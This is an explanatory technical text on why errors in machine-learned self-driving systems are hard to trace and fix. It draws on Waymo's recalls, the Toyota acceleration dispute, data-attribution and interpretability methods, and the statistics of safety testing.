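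Humbatova and colleagues then filtered out most of the general reports. They analysed 1,059 reports, corrections and forum discussions, and interviewed 20 researchers and developers. The resulting taxonomy has 92 specific types of fault in five groups: the structure of the model, the format of its inputs, training (the largest group), the use of GPUs, and the use of programming libraries.

Some of these faults can be traced to a line of code. One developer's program loaded images with the colour values in the wrong position, yet it ran without an error message, and the developer never understood how it could run. Correcting the line is easy once someone finds it, but if the bug affected training, its effects remain in the weights until the developer retrains the model.

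Other faults are in a line of code whose only flaw is a poorly chosen value. One such value is the learning rate, a number the developer types in to set the size of each training step. No specification gives the right learning rate, so developers find a good one by trial and error. One interviewee found that changing it by a factor of 10 or 100 altered accuracy by up to 10 to 15 per cent. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same taxonomy to classify 25 faults from a public collection, and 7 of them concern settings of this kind.

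Researchers find different kinds of fault depending on where they look. The interviewees mentioned a lack of training data 14 times and wrong labels 12 times. The bug reports and forum discussions never mentioned a lack of data and mentioned wrong labels only once, perhaps because few people take such problems to a programming forum. These counts do not measure what share of errors in vehicles or weapons comes from bugs, but they are a good reason to check the code and data handling before attributing an error to the learned model.

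### The Toyota dispute

Errors in conventional code can also be hard to trace. Around 2010, many Toyota drivers reported that their cars had accelerated on their own. Conventional software controlled the engines. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the road safety regulator NHTSA enlisted NASA engineers in March 2010 to look for electronic causes. MPR News' *Government finds no electronic flaws in Toyotas* (2011) reports that the engineers examined nine cars whose owners had complained and reviewed 280,000 lines of code.

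They found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused the large accelerations. NHTSA said the only known causes were accelerator pedals that stuck and floor mats that trapped them, according to the trade magazine Work Truck.

Two years later, experts for the plaintiffs in a trial over a fatal crash reached a different conclusion. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy that campaigned on the issue, summarised their testimony. The software expert Michael Barr said that a part of the engine software called Task X had probably stopped running. Philip Koopman, who later analysed the Cruise crash, criticised the software's more than 10,000 global variables, which any part of a program can read and change. The jury found against Toyota.

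Barr blamed a task rather than a specific line of code. In testimony quoted by IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), he said only that Task X was "more likely than not" the cause. Experts who had read the source code still disagreed about whether software was to blame at all.

Conventional code is thus harder to trace in practice than the stopping-distance example suggests. But the two sides in the Toyota case disagreed about what had happened inside the car, and a record of which tasks were running at the time could have settled much of the argument. With a learned component, engineers can have a complete record of the input, the weights and every intermediate value and still find no line to correct.

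## What happens when engineers try to find and fix the fault?

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least five recalls of its driverless taxis with the regulator NHTSA. In a recall, a manufacturer formally reports a safety defect and says what it will do about it. None of these cars had to go to a workshop, because Waymo owns the whole fleet and can update the software or limit where the cars drive. The November figures in the table come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), and the others come from Waymo's reports to NHTSA.

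| Recall | Unintended behaviour | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084, December 2025 | Driving on while a school bus still shows its stop signals | 3,067 | Software update |
| 26E026, May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on a faster road | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive; final remedy in development |
| 26E035, June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones at speed | 3,871 | Software update and closer remote support |
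| 26E086, November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving; final remedy in development |
| A second recall in November 2026 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Software update |

In the first three recalls, Waymo left the cause of the defect blank on NHTSA's form. Its explanations, given under the description of the defect, cover what the cars did and what the software prioritised. They don't mention a model, training data or code, so any statement about which parts were learned is an inference.

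### The school-bus recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued along its other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from a news report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

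Waymo's recall report, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains what its engineers found when they investigated why their cars had begun to pass school buses more often. The software has features that keep a car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. These features had not caused this behaviour before, but a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes treated itself as being in the way and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

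The report gives this chronology:

- Mid-September 2025: Waymo deploys the August release widely.
- 22 September: in the first event that Waymo later attributed to the defect, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on. The report does not say whether this was the Atlanta incident of the same day.
- October: engineers identify the behaviour and develop a change to the software.
- 30 October: a safety committee decides to release the change as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule.
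- 5 to 17 November: after validating the hotfix, Waymo installs it in all affected cars.
- 2 December: Waymo's Safety Board considers how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decides on a recall.

With the hotfix, the software no longer prioritises clearing the road over waiting for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout. By then the engineers had identified the release, the change within it and the older feature that the change had disrupted, which is more than many investigations of ordinary software achieve.

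### How an unchanged feature can start to misfire

Suppose a car drives on whenever the predicted probability that a bus is about to move off is above 0.5. The old prediction model gives a waiting school bus a probability of 0.3, so the car stays where it is. A new model predicts most traffic better but gives this bus 0.6, so the car drives on. An engineer who tested the rule alone would find nothing wrong, and one who tested the new model alone might see a higher score than the old model's. Sculley and colleagues warned of this kind of entanglement, which here is between two parts of one system.

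The engineers could add an exception that forbids clearing the road for a school bus with active signals. The exception applies regardless of the model's prediction, but only if the software detects that the signals are active. If the sun washes out the lights and a parked van hides the stop arm, the car may still drive past the bus, this time because the software missed the signals.

Waymo has not published any such rule or threshold. The software's predictions about other road users were probably learned, because the company has said elsewhere that a trained module makes them. The feature that avoids blocking other vehicles could be a written rule, a trained tendency or a mixture of both. The recall report says the software "reasoned" that it should proceed, but engineers use this word for both written logic and trained models.

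### Incidents after the hotfix

The Austin Independent School District reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had announced the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some may have involved cars that did not have the update yet, since the rollout lasted until the 17th. Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

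The rollout cannot explain an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus stopped to pick up pupils at about 7:55 a.m. on a road with two lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way stopped for it, and three human-driven cars then overtook the bus. The taxi's software sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before the agent answered "No". The taxi then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

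The software apparently could not establish with enough confidence whether the signals were active, a judgement that probably depends on a learned model. It then followed a wrong answer from a person. Waymo's recall report had described a different behaviour, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the software treated the taxi as being in the bus's way. The hotfix could therefore have worked as intended without preventing this incident. The NTSB is also investigating an incident two days later, which involved a bus on a special-needs route, and has not yet determined a probable cause for either.

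NHTSA had already asked about remote assistance in *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, dated 3 December 2025, which requested the criteria that the software or a remote worker uses to decide that a car may pass a stopped school bus. The agency also asked for an explanation of each decision and for video of each incident, combined with the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. With this material, investigators could tell whether the car made a wrong prediction, missed a signal or received a wrong answer from a remote worker.

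Some incidents may also predate the August release. Atlanta's schools counted nine since May 2025 in which Waymo cars passed their buses, according to Education Week (2026), although all nine may have happened after the release. Waymo reported "increased rates" of such events, which implies that they had happened occasionally before. If so, undoing the effect of the release would bring the number back to its earlier level but not to zero.

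NHTSA opened a separate investigation after a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA, had minor injuries. Nothing published so far connects this collision with the behaviour around school buses.

### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate and can lead to a demand for another recall. According to the agency's document, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said it had finished installing the hotfix. The agency will also look for the causes of these later incidents.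 It treats the total number of incidents as confidential.

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 12 incidents in the nine weeks between mid-September and 17 November, or 1.3 a week, and 18 afterwards. If those 18 were spread over the roughly 40 school weeks that followed, the rate fell by about two thirds, to 0.45 a week. But if they all happened in the 15 weeks to the beginning of March, the rate hardly changed, at 1.2 a week. Outsiders would need the dates of the incidents to tell these cases apart, and also the number of school buses the cars met, which NHTSA asked Waymo for in December 2025.

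Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March. If that is right, something changed in the spring, although fewer citations do not necessarily mean fewer violations. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, while reports from Atlanta depend on somebody seeing the violation.

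The published counts are hard to compare. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026) places all 19 after the update, but the Reuters story does not. The 12 citations in Waymo's report all date from before the rollout ended.

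Koopman disputes Waymo's comparison with human drivers. By his rough estimate, the company's cars broke the law around school buses perhaps ten times as often as people do. Neither side has published figures that would settle this. The incident of 12 January shows that people often ignore the rule too, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers.

He also asked whether the violations were new. If they were, he argued, Waymo's earlier miles were little evidence of how its cars now handled school buses, because the cars had driven those miles with different software. Waymo's report supports this argument, since it dates the behaviour to the August release. The cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, all of them before that release.

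### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo says in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car responded wrongly to a hazard it had correctly detected, whereas Cummings counts driving into floodwater among missed detections.

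Waymo does not explain why its software responded this way on faster roads. One possible reason is the same trade-off that led Uber to suppress emergency braking. A deep flood and a harmless sheet of water can look alike from a distance, and a car that stopped for both on a fast road would risk being hit from behind. It is unknown whether a learned model or a written rule made the choice.

The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on such roads. This made the cars' operating domain smaller but left their driving behaviour unchanged. NHTSA did not accept this as a complete remedy. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), it noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

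### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo tried several times in 2026 to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. The company's report, published by NHTSA as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers events up to June, and press accounts of its November recall cover the later ones.

| Dates in 2026 | Events | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricts freeway driving until it has measures that improve the cars' response to closures |
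| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction | Restricts freeway driving again and updates the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes in eight incidents | Updates the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes | Stops all freeway driving on 18 November |

Cars with the same software have the same weaknesses, so a mistake can spread through a fleet in a way that one human driver's mistake does not. Seven cars drove between cones on a single day. If they came to the same closure under similar conditions, they were in effect repeating a single error.

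The June report says the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave higher priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It doesn't specify which reason applied to which car. Failing to recognise the zone points to a fault in perception, which is mostly learned in Waymo's cars. Wrong priorities point to a fault in planning, which may involve both learned components and hand-written code.

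Waymo first filed the report with NHTSA on 17 June, describing the remedy only in general terms, as software improvements and extra operating procedures. According to the more detailed version of 2 July, the updated software recognises construction zones better and ranks them higher among freeway hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may already be in one, which helps if recognition and ranking have both failed. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote workers more ways to help a car that enters one. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the new software.

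About three months later, cars were entering closed lanes again. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that the incidents involved fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The June recall had covered the fifth generation, so the remedy evidently did not fix the problem even in those cars. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". That wording suggests, but does not confirm, that the update was meant to keep cars away from closures rather than teach them to recognise cones. Three days after the update, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

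The next day, according to Rivers, a Waymo car tried to overtake police slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo then suspended freeway driving in the rest of the country. Waymo filed the new recall, 26E086, on 19 November.

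Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents in closed lanes. It told the press that the November recalls were "standard steps" in how it validates and refines its technology. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the company described the closed-lane problem as one that arises in unusual circumstances. But 11 incidents in under six weeks are a lot for an unusual event, unless the cars passed a very large number of closures without trouble, and the published accounts do not include that number.

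### One problem or several?

The other recall of 19 November concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand. According to Rivers, the cars did not stay stopped for an officer's signals, and Waymo had corrected this before it filed the recall. This resembles what happened around school buses, where a car also stopped correctly and then set off too early. Waymo has not said whether the feature that avoids blocking other vehicles was involved again.

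These recalls may have unrelated causes and only look alike from outside. They may also share a weakness in the training data, where special signals that override the normal rules are rare. A stop sign on a bus or in a crossing guard's hand, for example, means something different from one on a post. Koopman finds this kind of difficulty typical of end-to-end machine learning, but he stresses that he does not know what caused the incidents, and Waymo's cars also have hand-written components and separate modules. The flooded road fits his explanation less well, since the software detected the water.

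If the causes are unrelated, each repair should hold, and new problems should appear elsewhere. If they share a weakness, each repair will cover only the situations engineers had in mind, and similar incidents will recur in slightly different forms. The freeway incidents look more like the second case. Waymo dealt with closed ramps in Phoenix, then with cones in the Bay Area, but its cars still misread cones in November. For school buses, there is too little public evidence to decide, because the only later incident described in detail depended on a human mistake.

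Engineers could narrow this down by replaying the recorded sensor data from each incident to see whether the software missed the cones or detected them and drove between them anyway. Better recognition could only have helped in the first case, and changing the priorities only in the second. Waymo presumably has these records and may have replayed them, but its public reports do not include the results.

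### Software updates and limits on driving

Waymo argues, according to Wilson, that recall rules do not suit software that improves continuously, but NHTSA insists that a remedy must demonstrably remove the safety risk. They disagree partly about what counts as a repair. Replacing a cracked brake hose removes the defect, whereas updating a driving model usually makes a mistake rarer, and nobody can tell from the new weights whether it will happen again. Waymo can therefore be right that an update improved the software while NHTSA is right that the defect remains.

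Limiting where the cars drive is a cruder remedy, but it works without a diagnosis. A car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane. Such limits make the service worse, and the protection ends when they are lifted, as happened when Waymo's cars returned to freeways in June. Waymo imposed limits within a day for floods and three times in 2026 for freeways. Austin's school district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads in the mornings and afternoons of school days, when children ride the buses, but Waymo refused.

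## Can an error be traced to the training data or to parts of the network?

Engineers can often find training examples, parts of an image or neurons that influenced an error. Showing that one of these caused the error is harder, because engineers have to change the suspected cause and see whether the error disappears. Researchers have done this very well for some small image classifiers and language models, but their results for driving models are much weaker.

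### Influence functions

Training data attribution means working out how a model's output would change if certain examples had been missing from its training data. For the toy car, this takes four quick retrainings. Retraining a large network once for each of a million images is impractical, so researchers use the trained model to estimate the effect of removing an image.

The classic estimate is the influence function, an idea from statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Removing a training example *z* changes the loss on a new input *t* by approximately

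(1/*n*) · g_tᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and g_z and g_t are the gradients of the loss on *z* and on *t*. g_z shows how *z* influenced the weights during training, and g_t shows how a change in the weights would affect the loss on *t*. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss, which is how quickly its gradient changes as the weights change. Where the curvature is low, the other examples constrain the weights less, so removing *z* moves them further.

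Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, its estimate of a lorry's length, and the loss is ½(*w* − *y*)², where *y* is the labelled length. The labels of 100 lorries average 12 metres, so training sets *w* to 12. One of these labels is wrong and gives a length of 32 metres. The gradient on that example is 12 − 32, or −20, and H is 1. For a new lorry 10 metres long, the gradient is 12 − 10, or 2. The formula predicts that removing the wrong label would change the loss on the new lorry by 2 × (−20) / 100, or −0.40. Retraining without that label gives a *w* of 11.80 and changes the loss by −0.38.

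The formula assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom, but neither is usually true of a deep network. The Hessian of ResNet-50, which has 25 million weights, would have about 625 trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence-function estimates with the results of removing a training example and training a little further. For the handwritten-digit test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation between the two was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 weights, 0.51 in one with 44,000 and 0.22 in ResNet-50. On ImageNet, it was below 0.15 for both images they tested.

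The ImageNet result partly reflects a badly posed question, since one image among 1.2 million has very little effect. When Basu and colleagues trained the network a little longer on all the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single example. They suggest measuring the influence of groups of examples instead. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) adds that, in deep networks, the formula generally predicts only the effect of briefly continuing training on changed data, not the effect of retraining completely.

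Influence functions are still useful for finding wrong labels, because a mislabelled example tends to strongly influence its own loss. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) found over 90 per cent of deliberately wrong labels on handwritten digits, with less than 1 per cent false positives. On chest X-rays, the influence scores of wrong and correct labels overlapped more.

### TRAK and MAGIC

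The most accurate early methods trained thousands of models on random parts of the data and measured the effect of each example directly. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, showed how to get similar accuracy from a handful of trained models:

1. For each training example, TRAK computes the gradient of the model's output.
2. It compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers by random projection.
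3. It treats the network as a linear model near its trained weights, for which a known formula estimates the effect of removing an example.
4. It averages the results over several trained models.

To check the estimates, Park and colleagues retrained models on random subsets of the data and compared their outputs with the predicted ones. In two of these tests, TRAK matched the older methods while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. They also applied TRAK to ImageNet classifiers, CLIP and a language model with 300 million weights. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that the linear approximation causes substantial errors but still separates very influential examples from unimportant ones, unless the compression is too strong. The proofs cover only models with fewer weights than training examples, which excludes many deep networks.

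In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid the approximations by calculating the derivative of an output through the entire training run. The method works backwards from the final output through every training step, adding up how much each example contributed. To test it, they removed a random 1 per cent of the training data, retrained the model and compared its output with the method's prediction. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

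MAGIC would suit an accident investigation because it makes predictions about one particular model, not the average result of retraining. But it requires the developer to have kept the starting weights and the order of the examples, and to have used a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects. The predictions also get worse when more data is removed, for example 20 per cent. For Gemma-2B, the method traced only the data used to adapt the pretrained model to a new task. If a car's detector inherited a flaw from a public pretrained model, tracing only the adaptation data would not find the images responsible.

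Tracing each output takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. If a driving model takes two weeks to train, tracing one error would take six to ten weeks on the same hardware. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computing needed to trace many outputs by combining several in each backward pass, and tests this on ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million weights.

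### What influential examples have in common with an error

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether the examples that attribution methods pick out contain what the model learned from them. They removed all the sentences with a certain grammatical pattern or fact from a text collection, then trained one language model with these sentences and one without, to confirm that the model learned the pattern from them. The examples that the methods scored highly were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern itself. Similarly, an engineer investigating why a vehicle failed to detect a cyclist might find training images that share only the lighting with that scene.

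*CUPID* (2025) points out that robots trained to imitate people learn to copy recorded actions, but that their success depends on many decisions in a row. An example can therefore improve the imitation score without helping the robot finish its task. CUPID uses influence functions to estimate how each demonstration affects the robot's success when it acts by itself, and *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC for a similar purpose. Similarly, in driving, the example that most affects a model's output for a single frame may have little to do with a crash.

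### Heat maps

A heat map, also called a saliency map, colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to an output. The simplest kind shows how sharply the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. People find these maps convincing when the colours trace an object, but an edge detector can trace objects without using the model.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a model has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the map each time. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A useful map should change a lot in both tests.

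Plain gradient maps passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which uses the last layer of image features. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Two other methods, including integrated gradients, gave mixed results. The positive and negative values in their maps changed, but the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised. An engineer could conclude from such a map that a model had recognised a pedestrian, although an untrained network would have produced much the same picture.

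The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls these checks a necessary condition, so a map can pass them and still be wrong. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites later work by Yona and Greenfeld showing that the weight test's result depends on the data.

No single method has replaced the failed ones. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies two existing methods so that much of the bird's outline disappears when the weights are random. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier built to show how much each patch of an image contributes. The classifier's maps changed greatly under the same test.

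Even an accurate heat map shows only where the relevant pixels are. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) explain in *Driving the Wrong Way* why this can mislead engineers who examine driving models. A heat map cannot easily display a property that affects the whole image, such as the weather, or an input that is not in the image, such as the car's speed. In one of their models, the network's structure itself made the centre of the image look important.

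### Features inside driving models

A neuron in a deep network often responds to several unrelated things. To separate them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of one layer. It learns to reproduce these outputs from a list of features, only a few of which can be active at a time. Researchers then look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what they have in common. Most of this work has been on language models. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an aircraft classifier. It cites earlier work on vision models to argue that looking at the images is not enough, and that researchers should also change the features in controlled experiments.

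*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments on a small driving model with one front camera. The model receives the planned direction (left, right or straight on) as an input, so it is less impressive that groups of features matched that direction in 98.3 per cent of scenes. The camera image accounted for about a third of the variation in the features, including its combined effects with the direction and the car's recent motion.

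The team then edited the images to change a green light to red. Certain features became more or less active, and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping. If these features caused the braking, amplifying them should also make the car brake. The effect went in the expected direction in 61 per cent of cases, when chance would give about 50, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.17. A feature's response to a red light is therefore a poor guide to what makes this model stop. The team tested only planned paths, not actual driving.

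Motzkus and Bernhard examined two larger driving models, which score many candidate paths and choose the best. In one of them, features that responded to a car ahead also affected the score for obeying traffic lights. They attribute this to a correlation in the training data, since a car close ahead often means a junction or a red light. In the other model, removing the rear camera's images did not change the features, which suggests the model had never learned to use that camera.

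They also switched off three features that seemed to have a harmful influence. The model's overall driving score rose from 0.50 to 0.59. The original model, without the autoencoder, scored 0.52. The score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.75 to 0.88, while the score for making progress fell from 0.64 to 0.54. Switching off the features clearly affected the model's behaviour, but some of the improvement may come from more cautious driving.

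### Finding and editing suspicious neurons

*DeepFault* (2019) ranks neurons with formulas that software engineers use to find suspicious lines of code. One of them, Tarantula, compares how often a neuron is active when the output is wrong with how often it is active when the output is right:

suspiciousness = *f* / (*f* + *s*)

Here *f* is the share of wrong outputs in which the neuron is active, and *s* is the share of right outputs in which it is active. A neuron that is active in 80 per cent of the wrong outputs and 20 per cent of the right ones has a score of 0.8.

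The study slightly changed correctly classified images to make the suspicious neurons more active, which could make the networks misclassify the images. Such neurons can therefore contribute to errors, but the test does not show that they caused the original ones. For example, if a detector performs badly in rain, a neuron that correctly responds to rain will also get a high score.

Other tools look for mistakes in how developers set up a network, such as an unsuitable mathematical function in one layer. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) compares such tools on a benchmark of artificial and real faults. For the real faults, the benchmark also includes alternative correct repairs, because a tool's repair can differ from the developer's and still be correct.

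Correcting a known error is fairly easy once engineers have chosen some weights to change. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that is guaranteed to correct every input on a given list. The paper also measures "drawdown", the accuracy lost on a separate set of inputs as a result of the repair.

Changing the toy car's first weight from 3 to 2 stops it braking for the drain cover but, like retraining, also makes it drive on towards the pedestrian in the reflective vest. Accuracy on the four training examples plus that pedestrian falls from 100 to 80 per cent.

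*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) points out that capping the number of edited weights does not limit how much a network's behaviour changes. It adds that methods that search for a repair by minimising a loss cannot guarantee that the error disappears, and that earlier methods based on formal verification did not work for networks of more than a few hundred neurons.

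### Investigating a missed cyclist

Suppose a car fails to brake at dusk for a cyclist in a long rain cape. The car recorded its sensor data, and the developer still has the model and its training images.

The engineers first replay the recording. *LFA* (2026) uses a common definition, by which a detector has missed an object if no predicted box of the right class has an overlap of at least 0.5 with the box marking the object. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In this case the detector did produce a good box, but with a confidence of only 0.31, and a written rule discarded everything below 0.40. The replay shows that the cyclist was lost at this rule, but it does not explain why the confidence was so low.

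Next, they edit the image, changing one thing at a time:

| Image | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 |
| Brighter | 0.35 |
| No hedge behind the cyclist | 0.33 |
| Jacket instead of the cape | 0.82 |
| A different cape | 0.30 |

The cape matters much more than the light or the hedge. The second cape is a control, because if the editing software had raised the confidence, the score would probably have risen there too. The edits show what this model reacts to in this scene, but not why. *CorrectAD* (2025) automates the diagnosis with a model that takes the camera images and planned path, outputs a likely cause such as dim light, and then describes the training data needed to correct the problem. The model's explanation is a guess unless it is tested with experiments like these edits.

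The engineers then search the training data with an attribution method. The 300 highest-scoring images show covered motorcycles that the labellers had left unmarked, so the detector may have learned to treat draped shapes as background. But the images may score highly for another reason. If the problem is that the training data contains hardly any images of cyclists in capes, the engineers have to find that out by counting them.

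To test the suspicion, they retrain the model without the 300 images, using five different random seeds. For comparison, they train five models on all the images and five without 300 randomly chosen ones:

| Training data | Models that detect the cyclist |
|---|---|
| All images | 1 of 5 |
| Without the covered motorcycles | 4 of 5 |
| Without 300 random images | 1 of 5 |

The difference between the first two rows is weaker evidence than it looks. If removing the motorcycles had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. With 20 models in each group and the same proportions, it would occur less than one time in 5,000.

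Retraining with different seeds shows how the 300 images generally affect models trained with the same recipe. To find out how they affected the model in the car, the engineers have to retrain from its starting weights, with the examples in the same order. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) runs its retraining checks this way, continuing from a saved point in the original run with the same data order. Even then, the images may not be the only cause, as with the toy car's drain cover.

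Finally, the engineers compare the old and new models on the whole test set and on other recorded drives. This shows whether the new model has lost an ability, such as recognising a parked motorcycle, but only for situations in the recordings. They also run the rest of the car's software on the new model's output, because correcting that output may not correct the unintended behaviour. The new model might detect the cyclist, for example, but half a second too late for the car to stop.

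## Can testing and safeguards stop these errors from causing harm?

Engineers can measure how often an error occurs and limit the harm it does even when they cannot explain it. A few million miles of driving can show whether a car injures people less often than human drivers do, but deaths are so rare that comparing death rates takes hundreds of millions of miles. Safeguards can stop errors that testing has not found, although many depend on the same sensors, data and assumptions as the model itself.

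### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a perfect record:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this means a system with a higher failure rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial. That is different from a 95 per cent probability that the system is good enough.

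*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applied the formula to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless car would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The death rate was almost the same in 2025, at 1.10 (NHTSA, 2026), but was 0.99 in the first quarter of 2026 (NHTSA, *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats*, 2026). At that rate, the requirement would rise to about 303 million miles, because it takes more miles to show an improvement on a lower death rate.

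One death during the test raises the requirement from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Even a car with half the human death rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would need to observe 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate close to the human one to within 20 per cent. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower injury rate than that of human drivers.

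The formula also assumes that every mile is an independent trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts this. A car that passes the same junction a thousand times in similar weather has faced fewer than a thousand different situations, so its mileage overstates *n*. Uber's test cars had driven the route of the Tempe crash about 50,000 times before one killed somebody there. Even if those trips had been independent, they would only have shown that the cars killed someone on fewer than about 1 in 17,000 trips.

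### Software updates and earlier miles

A record of safe miles describes one version of the software in one set of conditions. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. He has made the same point about Waymo's school-bus violations.

Waymo's total mileage rose from just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 (Quartz, 2026) to 271.3 million at the end of June, or about 4 million miles a week. If the company replaced its software every six weeks, each version would drive about 24 million miles. A version with no deaths over that distance could still have a death rate of up to 12.5 per 100 million miles, 11 times the human rate. A single version would need about 70 weeks to drive 275 million miles.

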